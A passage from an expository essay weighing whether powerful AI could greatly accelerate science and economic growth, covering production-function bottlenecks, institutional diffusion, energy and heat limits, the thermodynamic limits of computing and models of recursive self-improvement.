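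Amodei anticipated part of this in a footnote. He expects powerful AI to help build still more powerful AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because the marginal returns to intelligence decrease and other factors become more important. The chain of experiments supports his view as long as the waiting time and the number of experiments stay the same, since going from hundredfold faster thinking to instant thinking saves only one month out of 21.

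His critics can answer that a far better mind would change those other numbers. It might infer from three experiments what ten would show, or invent a test that takes a day. They doubt that anyone can be confident no such shortcut exists, since AI systems could devote more thought to a single problem than all of civilisation has so far.

The strength of this answer depends on what researchers are waiting for. If they are waiting for equipment, staff or permission, robots and better organisation could save a lot of time, and Amodei's forecast may be too cautious. A study of whether a tumour returns within ten years is harder to shorten. Researchers would need an earlier sign that reliably predicts the outcome, and they would have to check it against real outcomes before trusting it. Amodei hopes for such signs in research on ageing, where he thinks reliable biological markers may be the most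 important missing tool.

Amodei may also understate in the essay what he considers possible. He says he wanted to avoid the tone of science fiction, which puts most people off, and that the pace he describes is probably close to what society can absorb without extreme turbulence. His omission of atomic-scale manufacturing is therefore only weak evidence that he thinks it can't be done.

### Whether hindsight makes the discoveries look easy

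The evidence from past discoveries may also be distorted by hindsight. Amodei chose discoveries that had already succeeded, and someone who knows how CRISPR turned out can easily see which clue mattered. Biologists at the time had many unexplained observations, most of which never led to anything important. In the 1980s they had seen a strange pattern of repeated DNA, but nobody demonstrated until 2007 that it belonged to an immune system. Part of the 25-year delay therefore went into experiments, which a more intelligent reader of the early papers could not have skipped.

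The other evidence has similar problems. Some great discoveries came from cheap, neglected projects, but many more such projects may have failed and been forgotten. A scientist who makes one important discovery attracts money and gifted students, which makes a second discovery more likely even if the first was luck.

The example of mRNA vaccines is stronger. Their supporters believed in the idea before it had succeeded but struggled to get backing, so better judgement by other scientists could have saved years, even without knowing the future.

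A defender of Amodei can also say that a large AI workforce doesn't need to recognise the right clue immediately. Suppose biology contains 10,000 neglected observations, of which ten could lead to major tools. Human researchers who picked at random would test about 1,000 for each success. If millions of AI copies studied all 10,000 and narrowed them to 500 without losing any of the ten, laboratories would need only about 50 tests for each success. Intelligence would be very valuable even though it couldn't replace the tests.

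Nobody knows how well an AI system could narrow such a list. Researchers could test this by giving a system only the scientific literature up to some past date, asking it to rank the most promising leads, and counting how many later proved important, but no one has yet done this on a large scale. The history of CRISPR is good evidence that some discoveries came later than they had to, but it can't show whether AI would speed up discovery by a factor of two or ten.

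### What AI laboratories claim now

In his 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI and treats that level of AI as the point at which the risks become a concern for civilisation as a whole. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the 2026 essay the follow-up to Amodei's earlier one and finds it entirely consistent with his previous statements.

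The heads of rival companies have made similar claims. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sees superintelligent AI as the ultimate tool for speeding up scientific discovery, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that advanced AI may solve physics. Both know more than most people about what their systems can do, but they also need investors and customers to believe in the benefits, so their agreement adds little to Amodei's evidence.

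## The view that experiments, equipment and institutions hold progress back

In the chain of ten experiments, even instant thinking made the project only six times as fast, because the cells and animals took as long to respond as before. Some economists think progress in general works this way. In their view, intelligence is one input among several, and once people have plenty of it, the pace depends on whatever is still scarce, such as laboratories, machines, skilled hands or the willingness of organisations to change. Amodei accepts much of this in his five factors, but he expects AI to get around most of them within a decade. Economists have a formula that helps show where he and they disagree.

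### Output from two inputs

A production function gives the output that an economy, a factory or a laboratory gets from its inputs. Suppose there are two inputs: physical capacity *P*, which covers machines, buildings and hands, and intelligence *I*. Economists often combine them in a function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [a × P^ρ + (1 − a) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here *Y* is output and *a*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on physical capacity. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is below 1, economists call the inputs complements, and a shortage of one puts a ceiling on output however much there is of the other. When σ is above 1, they call them substitutes, and enough of one can make up for any shortage of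 the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes P^a × I^(1−a), and output has no ceiling but grows more slowly than intelligence.

Take equal weights, with physical capacity fixed at 1 and intelligence starting at 1, so that output also starts at 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to

Y = 2I / (1 + I)

Ten times as much intelligence raises output to 1.82 times its original level, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98 times. Even unlimited intelligence only doubles output. If the elasticity is instead 1, output is the square root of *I*, so a millionfold rise in intelligence gives a thousandfold rise in output.

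| Elasticity | Output when I = 10 | I = 100 | I = 1,000,000 | Unlimited I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30 | about 250,000 | no ceiling |

The ceiling also depends on the weights. For any elasticity σ below 1, unlimited intelligence multiplies output by (1/a)^(σ/(1−σ)), where *a* is the weight on the other input. The chain of experiments is a case of this function with an elasticity of 0.5. Waiting took up a sixth of the original time, so *a* is 1/6 and the ceiling is 6. This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law in computer engineering.

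### Intelligence saturation

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution working paper, neuroscientist Konrad Kording and labour economist Ioana Marinescu (2025) apply this function to the whole economy. They divide production into an intelligence sector, which covers all work that people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers all work that requires someone to be physically present. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take. About 30% of workers start in the physical sector. Each sector combines workers with its own kind of capital, and workers move to whichever sector pays them more.

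The model assumes that AI can replace people in every intelligence task, but that machines can't profitably replace them in physical work because robots get cheaper much more slowly than AI. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of the average industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, while the price of having AI do a given task halves roughly every six months. At that rate, AI gets five times cheaper in about 14 months, compared with about 30 years for robots. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and physical work at 0.6, which makes the two complements.

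The model's main result is called intelligence saturation. If physical output stays fixed, each further addition of AI raises total output by less, and total output levels off. Kording's newsletter piece *Intelligence saturation* gives the example of a baseball player with an infinitely clever brain, who would still miss some balls because his arm can only move so fast.

Kording and Marinescu focus mainly on wages. In their baseline, with the amount of AI held fixed, wages first rise as automation spreads, because physical workers benefit from cheaper thinking, and later fall as people who have lost intelligence jobs move into physical ones. If AI instead doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the five years that automation takes and then level off. If AI doubles every two years and the elasticity is 1.33, wages fall before automation is complete and afterwards grow without limit.

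Even someone who accepts saturation could expect AI to make people much richer, because the ceiling can still be high. Kording and Marinescu put a weight of 0.2 on the physical sector, a value they chose to illustrate the rise and fall in wages. If both sectors started with an output of 1, total output under their function could rise about elevenfold before it levelled off, as much as in 120 years of growth at 2% a year. The other weights they try, 0.35 and 0.1, give ceilings of about 5 and 32 times the starting output.

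The evidence offered that the benefits of greater intelligence level off is uneven. Some research finds that cognitive ability declines slightly among the top 3% of earners, but people differ far less from each other than from a superintelligence, and luck and connections also affect pay. Surveys from late 2024 suggest that generative AI saved American workers about 1.4% of their time, but today's systems are much more capable and firms have had longer to adopt them. The history of computing is better evidence. The price of computation has halved about every two years for decades, yet information technology added at most one percentage point to annual growth, even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. However, the same pattern could occur if intelligence were very useful but people took a long time to reorganise their work around it.

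### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones and several co-authors have reached similar conclusions by treating production as a chain of tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) relays his example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold. The shuttle would have been lost even if everything else on it had been perfect. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide which hypothesis to test. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) traces the idea to the economist William Baumol and says that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

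Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out how much an economy would gain if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This is the ceiling from the two-input formula, with 1 − *s* as the weight on everything that stays the same. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so with an elasticity of 0.5, free and unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti suppose that thinking jobs account for half of all pay, or a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in those jobs would raise GDP by 50% if the elasticity were 0.5 and would more than triple it if the elasticity were 0.75. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain would be about 19%, which their draft gives as 18%.

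These gains are one-off and assume that the list of automated tasks stays fixed. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research, which leads to better machines and more automation. In one version, machines improve as they have across American business since 1950. Growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040, and becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need a person. The model no longer describes a possible economy once income becomes infinite, but income would rise very rapidly before that point.

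The simulations rely on weak measurements. Jones and Tonetti estimated how much work machines had taken over in each decade by asking an OpenAI research tool to label lists of tasks, and they warn that their numbers are preliminary. The long record of American growth supports their argument better. Income per person has risen by about 2% a year since 1870. Electricity, antibiotics, aircraft and the internet did not visibly change that trend, though nobody knows how much growth would have slowed without them.

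GDP is also an imperfect guide to welfare. Conversable Economist, whose author edits the journal in which Jones published his argument, suggests that AI's contribution to health could matter more to people than its effect on growth. A cheap pill that prevented dementia might greatly improve millions of lives while adding little to GDP. But medicine has weak links too, since a hospital can't act on a brilliant diagnosis if it has no surgeon.

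### Why steady progress takes more and more researchers

Research has its own version of the problem. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb split the rate of progress in a field into two parts:

rate of progress = progress per researcher × number of researchers

For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. In a Korea Times column, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Kording and Marinescu cite a finding by Bloom and his co-authors that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and his co-authors also found that progress per researcher has fallen in agriculture and medicine. Kording and Marinescu treat these declines as evidence that intelligence saturates.

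The finding fits saturation, but another possible explanation is that researchers made the easy discoveries first. In that case, more intelligence would still help, but each discovery would take more effort than the last.

A rough calculation shows how much a larger research workforce could speed up progress. If the eighteenfold rise was spread over about twenty doublings, each doubling needed around 16% more work than the one before. Over the next ten years, a workforce that stayed the same size would then complete about four doublings, and one a hundred times as large would complete about thirty. A hundred times the effort would produce only seven or eight times the progress, but those ten years would still bring as much progress as sixty years at the old pace.

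The calculation is much too optimistic as a forecast. Thirty doublings would make chips a billion times denser, which the size of atoms would presumably prevent. The calculation also assumes that the extra researchers would never duplicate each other's work and would all have the equipment they needed. AI could multiply the number of researchers by a hundred much sooner than anyone could build a hundred times as many chip factories for them to experiment in.

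### How long institutions take to change

Even when researchers have found a method and engineers can build it, people still have to adopt it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly and unevenly, as earlier technologies did. They distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review on the legal site Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms everywhere start to rely on the tool. Better AI speeds up invention directly, but diffusion requires people to learn new skills, reorganise their work and rewrite rules, which they do at a human pace. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, but electricity took another fifty years to transform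 factories and cities, as Jones notes in the article that Conversable Economist quotes.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that by "normal" they don't mean mundane or predictable. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative technology with potentially broad benefits. They still expect "the speed of human and organizational change" to limit the pace of transformation more than progress in AI itself does. They value institutions as a source of stability but say that these need serious reform. On this view some of the delay is worthwhile, because a hospital that adopted every new treatment within a week would sometimes harm its patients.

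A superintelligence might need less adjustment from its users than electricity did. A factory owner in 1900 had to redesign the building to get much out of electric motors. An AI system that can do a whole job could work more like a contractor, and firms already know how to hire contractors. New companies built around AI could also take customers from those that are slow to change. Competition puts less pressure to change on hospitals, regulators, schools and courts, which strongly affect how well people live.

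Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that do the same in turn. Bostrom and Amodei both expect something of this kind, so much of the disagreement is about whether it will happen. Even if it does, Narayanan expects institutions to slow the effects, because he thinks no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

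### Four per cent of the Manhattan Project

In his Korea Times column, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, uses the atomic bomb project to test what brilliant minds can do alone. The American government gathered some of the world's best physicists at Los Alamos to design the weapon. Mukunda cites figures from the historian Alex Wellerstein showing that the laboratory accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

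The project needed far more than physicists, but their small share of the cost doesn't mean they contributed little. The plants would have been useless without the design, and scientists and engineers also had to work out how to run them. The government built a new industry in about three years, which suggests that people can expand physical capacity very fast when they want to. It might have finished sooner with better designs, more workers and no arguments about money.

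Mukunda's other example is open to the same reply. In 1903, Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', and his aircraft fell into the Potomac. The Wrights tested up to 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Mukunda concludes that intelligence needs quick, clear feedback from the world. This is right, but ingenuity can make experiments less scarce. The Wrights got their feedback cheaply because they had thought of a good way to test wings without building aircraft.

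### Building more of what is scarce

Saturation depends on physical capacity staying fixed or growing slowly. The main reply is that superintelligence would expand physical capacity. It could design robots that could build laboratories, power plants and more robots.

In the production function with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited intelligence, output is twice physical capacity, so the two grow at the same rate. American businesses increased their capital by about 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, according to official figures cited by Kording and Marinescu. At that rate, capacity doubles in about 21 years. If robots could double it every five years, output would rise fourfold in a decade, and if they could double it every year, output would rise about a thousandfold. The elasticity is the same in all three cases, so someone can accept that intelligence and equipment are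 complements and still expect explosive growth.

Jones and Tonetti reach the same conclusion with more elaborate mathematics. Once machines can do every task, capital can produce more capital without waiting for workers, and growth explodes. If people remain necessary for even 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year. The tasks they think may need people for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Their final result therefore depends on the last few tasks, about which the history of automation provides little evidence.

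Optimists expect machines to reach these tasks sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because it puts automation earlier than Jones will consider. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the two camps' disagreement to how seriously they take bottlenecks. A reader of Kording's newsletter argued that if today's robots are clumsy mainly because their software is poor, better AI would improve them almost as fast as it improves everything else. Progress would probably be slower if the main problem is motors, batteries and hands.

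Kording and Marinescu treat robots as a limitation of their model, but argue that if robots took over much physical work, economists could count that work as done by machines and keep the same mathematics. This is true as long as people still do a substantial part of the work. They consider full replacement unlikely because complex robots are expensive and regulation may raise the cost further. However, robots could quickly become less expensive if they started to build other robots.

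More equipment wouldn't remove every bottleneck. Long studies of patients would still take years, and even if robots could build a hospital in a month, the treatments used there would still need approval. More equipment would help most with goods that depend on machines and materials, such as housing and energy.

### What is known about the elasticity

Kording and Marinescu say that nobody has directly measured the elasticity between intelligence and physical work, and they borrow a value of 0.6 from a study of capital and labour in American manufacturing. Kording adds that economists could measure the elasticity between intelligence and physical work, and should be doing so.

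Nearly all estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies with an average of 0.3, a recent paper that found about 0.4 to 0.5, and the manufacturing study, which found 0.5 to 0.7. They also cite evidence from computers. If people could easily substitute cheap computing for other inputs, they would buy so much more of it that its share of total income would rise. The share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0% despite the enormous growth in computing power, as we would expect if the elasticity were below 1.

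None of this settles the matter for superintelligence. Labour includes physical work as well as thinking, and capital includes software as well as lorries, so the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour isn't the elasticity between intelligence and physical work. Economists have also estimated it from fairly modest changes in the mix of inputs. The formula assumes that the elasticity would stay the same if intelligence became a million times more plentiful, and nobody has observed a change close to that size.

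The elasticity may also rise as people find new ways of doing things. Engineers can replace some crash tests with simulations, and a video call can sometimes replace a clinic visit. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology could keep turning physical tasks into virtual ones, in which case intelligence might never saturate. A superintelligence would presumably look for such replacements, but it couldn't simulate a bodily process that nobody yet understood.

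How laboratories respond as AI gets cheaper could provide some of the missing evidence. If a growing share of their budgets goes to equipment, materials and technicians, that would suggest the elasticity is below 1. If they instead spend a growing share on AI and find ways to run fewer experiments, that would suggest it is above 1.

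## The view that physical limits come first: energy, heat, computation and prediction

Robots that built more robots could end a shortage of laboratories and factories, but they would need energy, and nearly all of that energy would end up as heat. Some economists and physicists expect limits on energy and heat to stop growth within a few centuries, or much sooner. But their arguments are about growth in energy use and output, and people might live very well without endless growth in either.

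### Three arguments that growth must end

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen based his case for physical limits on entropy, a measure of disorder. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never falls. A lump of coal has low entropy and can drive an engine. Once the coal has burned, its energy remains in warm air and smoke but can't drive the engine again. *Econophysics and the Entropic Foundations of Economics* quotes his description of the economic process as a continuous transformation of low entropy into "irrevocable waste". In *Energy And Economic Myths* (1975), he attributed the belief in inexhaustible resources to a hope that people could defeat the entropy law. In *The Steady State and Ecological Salvation* (1977), he added that even an economy that had stopped growing could not stay the same for ever.

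The second law of thermodynamics is sound, but the Earth is not an isolated system. Sunlight brings in low-entropy energy, and the planet radiates high-entropy heat into space. Georgescu-Roegen accepted that this gives people temporary relief. The Sun should keep shining for about five billion years, so in practice his argument depends on how much sunlight arrives and how much of it people need.

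In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Tom Murphy starts from world energy use of 18 terawatts (trillion watts) and assumes it grows by 2.3% a year, which is tenfold each century. People would then use more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in just over 400 years, and the Sun's whole output in 1,300. They would need the output of every star in the Milky Way 1,100 years after that, although light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Murphy presents this as an illustration of how absurd the extrapolation is, not as a forecast.

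Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a similar argument about the whole economy in *This Can't Go On*. He says that growth of a few per cent a year is very unusual in human history and can't last much longer on that scale. At 2% a year, the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years, a multiple larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Vinding quotes a version by the economist Robin Hanson in *The future of growth* (2020), in which output doubles every fifteen years and grows by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years.

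Karnofsky's *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* responds to the many readers who objected that creative people could keep making life better without using more atoms. The objection has some force, because a novel's value doesn't depend on how much paper it uses. But in an economy 10⁷⁰ times as large as today's, each atom would have to support more than today's entire world output, and nobody has described how it could.

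The argument is weaker for welfare than for output. If each doubling of income improves a life by the same amount, growth by a factor of 3 × 10⁷⁰ brings only about 234 such improvements. Growth could stop after ten or twenty doublings and still leave people far better off than they are now.

### How much energy people can use

Sunlight arrives at the top of the atmosphere with a power of 1,360 watts per square metre, and the Earth reflects about 29% of it. Multiplying the rest by the area of the disc that the Earth presents to the Sun gives

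1,360 × 0.71 × (1.27 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts

or 120,000 TW. People use about 20 TW, a six-thousandth of that.

Suppose ten billion people each used 10 kilowatts, roughly what an American uses today, including industry and transport. The total would be 100 TW, or 0.08% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on Murphy's blog Do the Math, estimates that solar panels of 20% efficiency on all the world's land would supply about 7,000 TW. Supplying 100 TW would take about 1.4% of that land. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* puts the absolute limit on any solar device's efficiency at about 70%, so better panels could in principle use much less land.

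Growth changes the picture quickly. At 2.3% a year, energy use would equal all absorbed sunlight after

100 × log₁₀(120,000 / 20) ≈ 378 years

Growth of 1% a year would delay this only to about 870 years.

Nuclear fusion would not remove the limit, because the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature. Murphy sets the power coming in equal to the power going out, which gives a surface temperature in kelvin of

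T = [(S + p) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33

Here *S* is the absorbed sunlight per square metre of the Earth's disc, about 960 watts, and *p* is the heat that people release, spread over the same area. The Stefan–Boltzmann constant, σ, is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and 33 is a rough allowance for the greenhouse effect. With no human heat, the formula gives 288 kelvin, or 15°C.

| Energy use | Share of absorbed sunlight | Years until then at 2.3% growth | Warming from the heat alone |
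|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW (now) | 0.02% | 0 | 0.01°C |
| 100 TW (ten billion people at 10 kW) | 0.08% | 70 | 0.05°C |
| 2,000 TW | 1.7% | 200 | 1°C |
| 20,000 TW | 17% | 300 | 10°C |
| 120,000 TW | 100% | 378 | 48°C |

The last column assumes that energy comes from fuels, fusion or panels in space. Sunlight that panels collect on the ground would mostly have warmed the Earth anyway. The formula leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice, which would increase the warming. Even so, heat from 100 TW would be a minor problem compared with today's greenhouse gases, while heat from 20,000 TW would be catastrophic.

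Everyone could therefore have a high standard of living within physical limits, but energy use on Earth cannot keep growing for long at its historical rate. By Murphy's figures, moving industry into space would postpone the limit by only about 900 years, by which time people would be using the Sun's whole output.

Energy use may level off long before heat forces it to. Murphy notes that its growth has slowed over the past fifty years. In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, the astronomer Corbet (2025) points out that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979, and suggests that a civilisation with a stable population may have little reason to want much more. Corbet also proposes that all technology reaches a plateau not very far above ours, which would explain why astronomers have found no trace of huge alien engineering projects. They would also find none if other civilisations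 were extremely rare, so the lack of traces is weak evidence for an early plateau.

### Materials and food

People use up fuels, but they don't use up metals. The copper in a discarded phone still exists, mixed with other things. CASSE's *Thermodynamic Roots of Economics*, from an organisation that campaigns for an economy of constant size, says that the second law rules out perfect recycling. It does rule out recycling that takes no energy. If a substance makes up a fraction *x* of the atoms in a simple mixture, the least work needed to extract one mole of it is approximately

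W = RT × ln(1/x)

where *R* is the gas constant, 8.3 joules per mole per kelvin. For copper at one atom in a million and room temperature, this comes to about 34,000 joules per mole, or 0.15 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. A kettle uses that much in a few minutes.

Real machines need vastly more energy than the thermodynamic minimum, since they have to dig up, crush and treat an enormous amount of material for each kilogram of copper. The excess is due more to poor methods and costly equipment than to the second law. Georgescu-Roegen proposed a new law of thermodynamics to show that a planet which exchanges energy but not matter with its surroundings must also run down, but physicists have not adopted it. Murphy worries, more practically, that known reserves of copper, cobalt and lithium may not provide centuries of easy supply, and that miners take the best ores first. A century of fairly stable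 metal prices suggests that better methods can make up for poorer ores, provided that energy stays cheap.

Feeding ten billion people takes little energy compared with the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Someone who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day takes in about 120 watts, so ten billion people would need 1.2 TW. Crops turn well under 1% of the sunlight that falls on them into food. At 0.5%, they would need 240 TW of sunlight, about 0.2% of what the Earth absorbs. Farmers run short of good land, fresh water and fertiliser long before they run short of sunlight. With enough cheap energy, they could desalinate seawater, make nitrogen fertiliser from air and grow more crops under cover. Hunger today is mainly a problem of poverty, war and distribution.

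In *Entropy and the Limits to Growth*, Kümmel (2024) defends the gloomier forecast of the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*. In the report's standard computer run, the world economy collapsed around 2030 because of scarce resources or pollution. Kümmel, a physicist, says that economists dismissed the report because they ignored thermodynamics. But the date came from assumptions about how fast people would find resources, cut pollution and have fewer children. Those rates depend on knowledge and institutions, so the date can't be derived from the second law of thermodynamics.

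### Whether the economy can grow without more energy

A haircut, a song and a piece of legal advice all have value but use little energy. When output grows without matching growth in resource use, economists call it decoupling. Murphy reports that world energy use has risen by about 2% a year while the energy used per dollar of output has fallen by about 1% a year, which together give economic growth of about 3%.

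Murphy argues that the economy can't grow indefinitely once energy use stops growing. If physical goods made up half the economy at that point, and total output still grew tenfold each century, their share would fall to 5% after a hundred years and 0.5% after two hundred. Food, energy and materials would become almost free, even though everybody needs them and nobody could produce more. Murphy thinks this is ridiculous, because one person could buy the whole supply and raise the price. He expects the physical share to stop falling at some point. If it stopped at a quarter, total output could only double after energy use levelled off.

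The argument is strongest when the supply barely covers what people need. A person can eat only so much, so if ten billion people had more than enough food and energy, both could stay cheap even with a fixed supply. Anyone who tried to buy the whole supply would also face rival producers and governments. Murphy's conclusion follows if people keep finding new uses for energy, and large-scale computing may be one such use.

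The disagreement depends on how easily other inputs can replace energy, as in the scarce-input model that economists apply to intelligence. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, a fixed energy supply caps output. Abbot and Malani's *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025) mainly uses a production function with an elasticity of exactly 1, which has no such cap. Under that function, waste heat constrains growth within a few hundred years or never, depending on which plausible assumptions are used. Faster population growth can postpone the limit by producing more inventions, but slower population growth can also postpone it by reducing energy use.

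Abbot and Malani also calculate that past improvements in productivity could support combined growth in population and income of 1.2% a year. They find from historical data that people switch away from resources that become scarce, and conclude that growth might last for a millennium or more. But past switching mostly replaced one resource with another, as when coal replaced wood, so it doesn't show that people could replace energy itself. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) predicts that information technology will speed up gains in efficiency only until they saturate. This fits the history of lighting, where Murphy estimates that LEDs are only a factor of three below the theoretical maximum efficiency for white light.

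On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith pokes fun at Murphy's account of beating an economics professor in an argument over dinner, but he accepts that exponential growth can't continue forever. It is still an open question how rich people could become before growth stops, and neither side can answer it from thermodynamics.

### The energy cost of computing

Physics also limits how much thinking a given amount of energy can support, including the thinking a superintelligence would do to supply missing knowledge. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, which can be derived from the second law of thermodynamics in a few lines.

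A memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasing the cell means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell then has only one possible state, so its entropy is zero. Since total entropy can't fall, the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature *T*, that means releasing heat of at least

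E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, compares this limit with current chips. It assumes that one arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10¹³, so efficiency could rise about three-million-fold. A one-gigawatt data centre at the limit would do as much computing as today's chips would with 3,000 TW, which is 150 times the power humanity now uses. Forethought expects only about a two-hundredfold improvement from the present kind of chip, so most of the gain would need a new technology.

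Landauer's minimum falls in proportion to temperature, although running a refrigerator in warm surroundings uses up the energy saved. The minimum doesn't apply to reversible computers, which never erase anything and can in principle run their calculations backwards. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, explains that even these would need energy to correct errors and take in new information.

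Sandberg describes other limits on very large computers. Components held together by chemical bonds would break up if they switched more than about 10¹⁵ times a second. A solid diamond sphere would collapse under its own weight at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres. Light would take 65 milliseconds to cross a sphere that size, long enough for a component at the maximum speed to switch 65 trillion times. A mind that large would have to work as many separate parts, because signals between them would be very slow compared with the speed of each part. These limits are so remote that they hardly affect whether AI could cure diseases.

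### How far AI itself could improve

Better software, better chip technology and more chips are all ways to get more from AI, and Forethought adds up the room for improvement in all three.

| Source of improvement | Tenfold gains still available | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | Comparison with how efficiently people learn |
| Chip technology | about 6 | Landauer's limit |
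| Chip production, energy from Earth | about 5 | Larger share of electricity, more solar power |
| Chip production, energy from space | about 9 more | The Sun's whole output |

The total is 23 tenfold gains with energy from Earth and 32 with all the Sun's energy.

The software figure is the least certain. Forethought estimated that a person's brain does about 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime, and guessed that GPT-6 would need 10²⁹ for its training. If the operations are equally useful, that gap leaves room for five tenfold gains. A judgement that better teaching material and better algorithms could outperform the human brain adds another four to ten tenfold gains. The total is nine to fifteen, and the figure of twelve is the middle of that range. A different guess about the brain could add or remove several tenfold gains.

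The estimate for energy from Earth also looks high. It assumes solar power could raise the economy's energy supply 3,000-fold. Starting from 20 TW, that would give 60,000 TW, more than eight times Murphy's figure for panels on all the world's land. Using Murphy's figure would remove about one of the 23 tenfold gains, so the overall conclusion would still hold.

Genewein and colleagues estimate how quickly AI developers are using up this room. Each year, the same money buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. The product, rounded down, is a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power. At that pace, 23 tenfold gains would take 23 years. But spending can't keep growing that fast for nearly that long, because it would soon exceed the output of the whole economy.

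Several things could stop progress in AI well before physical limits do. Genewein and colleagues list a shortage of good training data, costs that outgrow returns, and limits to what current neural network designs can achieve. Research may become harder, developers may be unable to test systems more capable than themselves, and governments may deliberately slow progress. AI systems may also be unable to form new concepts, having learned theirs from people. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained only on writing from before Newton could have worked out general relativity. The thought experiment gives some support to this concern, but such a model would also lack later observations, and Newton's own generation couldn't have worked out the theory either. Each obstacle has a possible remedy, such as learning from simulations or experiments, and Genewein and colleagues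 leave open which obstacles would prove decisive.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out how quickly recursive self-improvement could proceed. In one simple model, AI researchers double their computing speed in two years, then work twice as fast and double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. The times add up to four years:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

The model therefore predicts infinite speed after four years. Ord proves that this can happen only if the time per round shrinks towards zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. If each round takes at least some fixed time, speed cannot become infinite by a finite date, however large the improvement per round.

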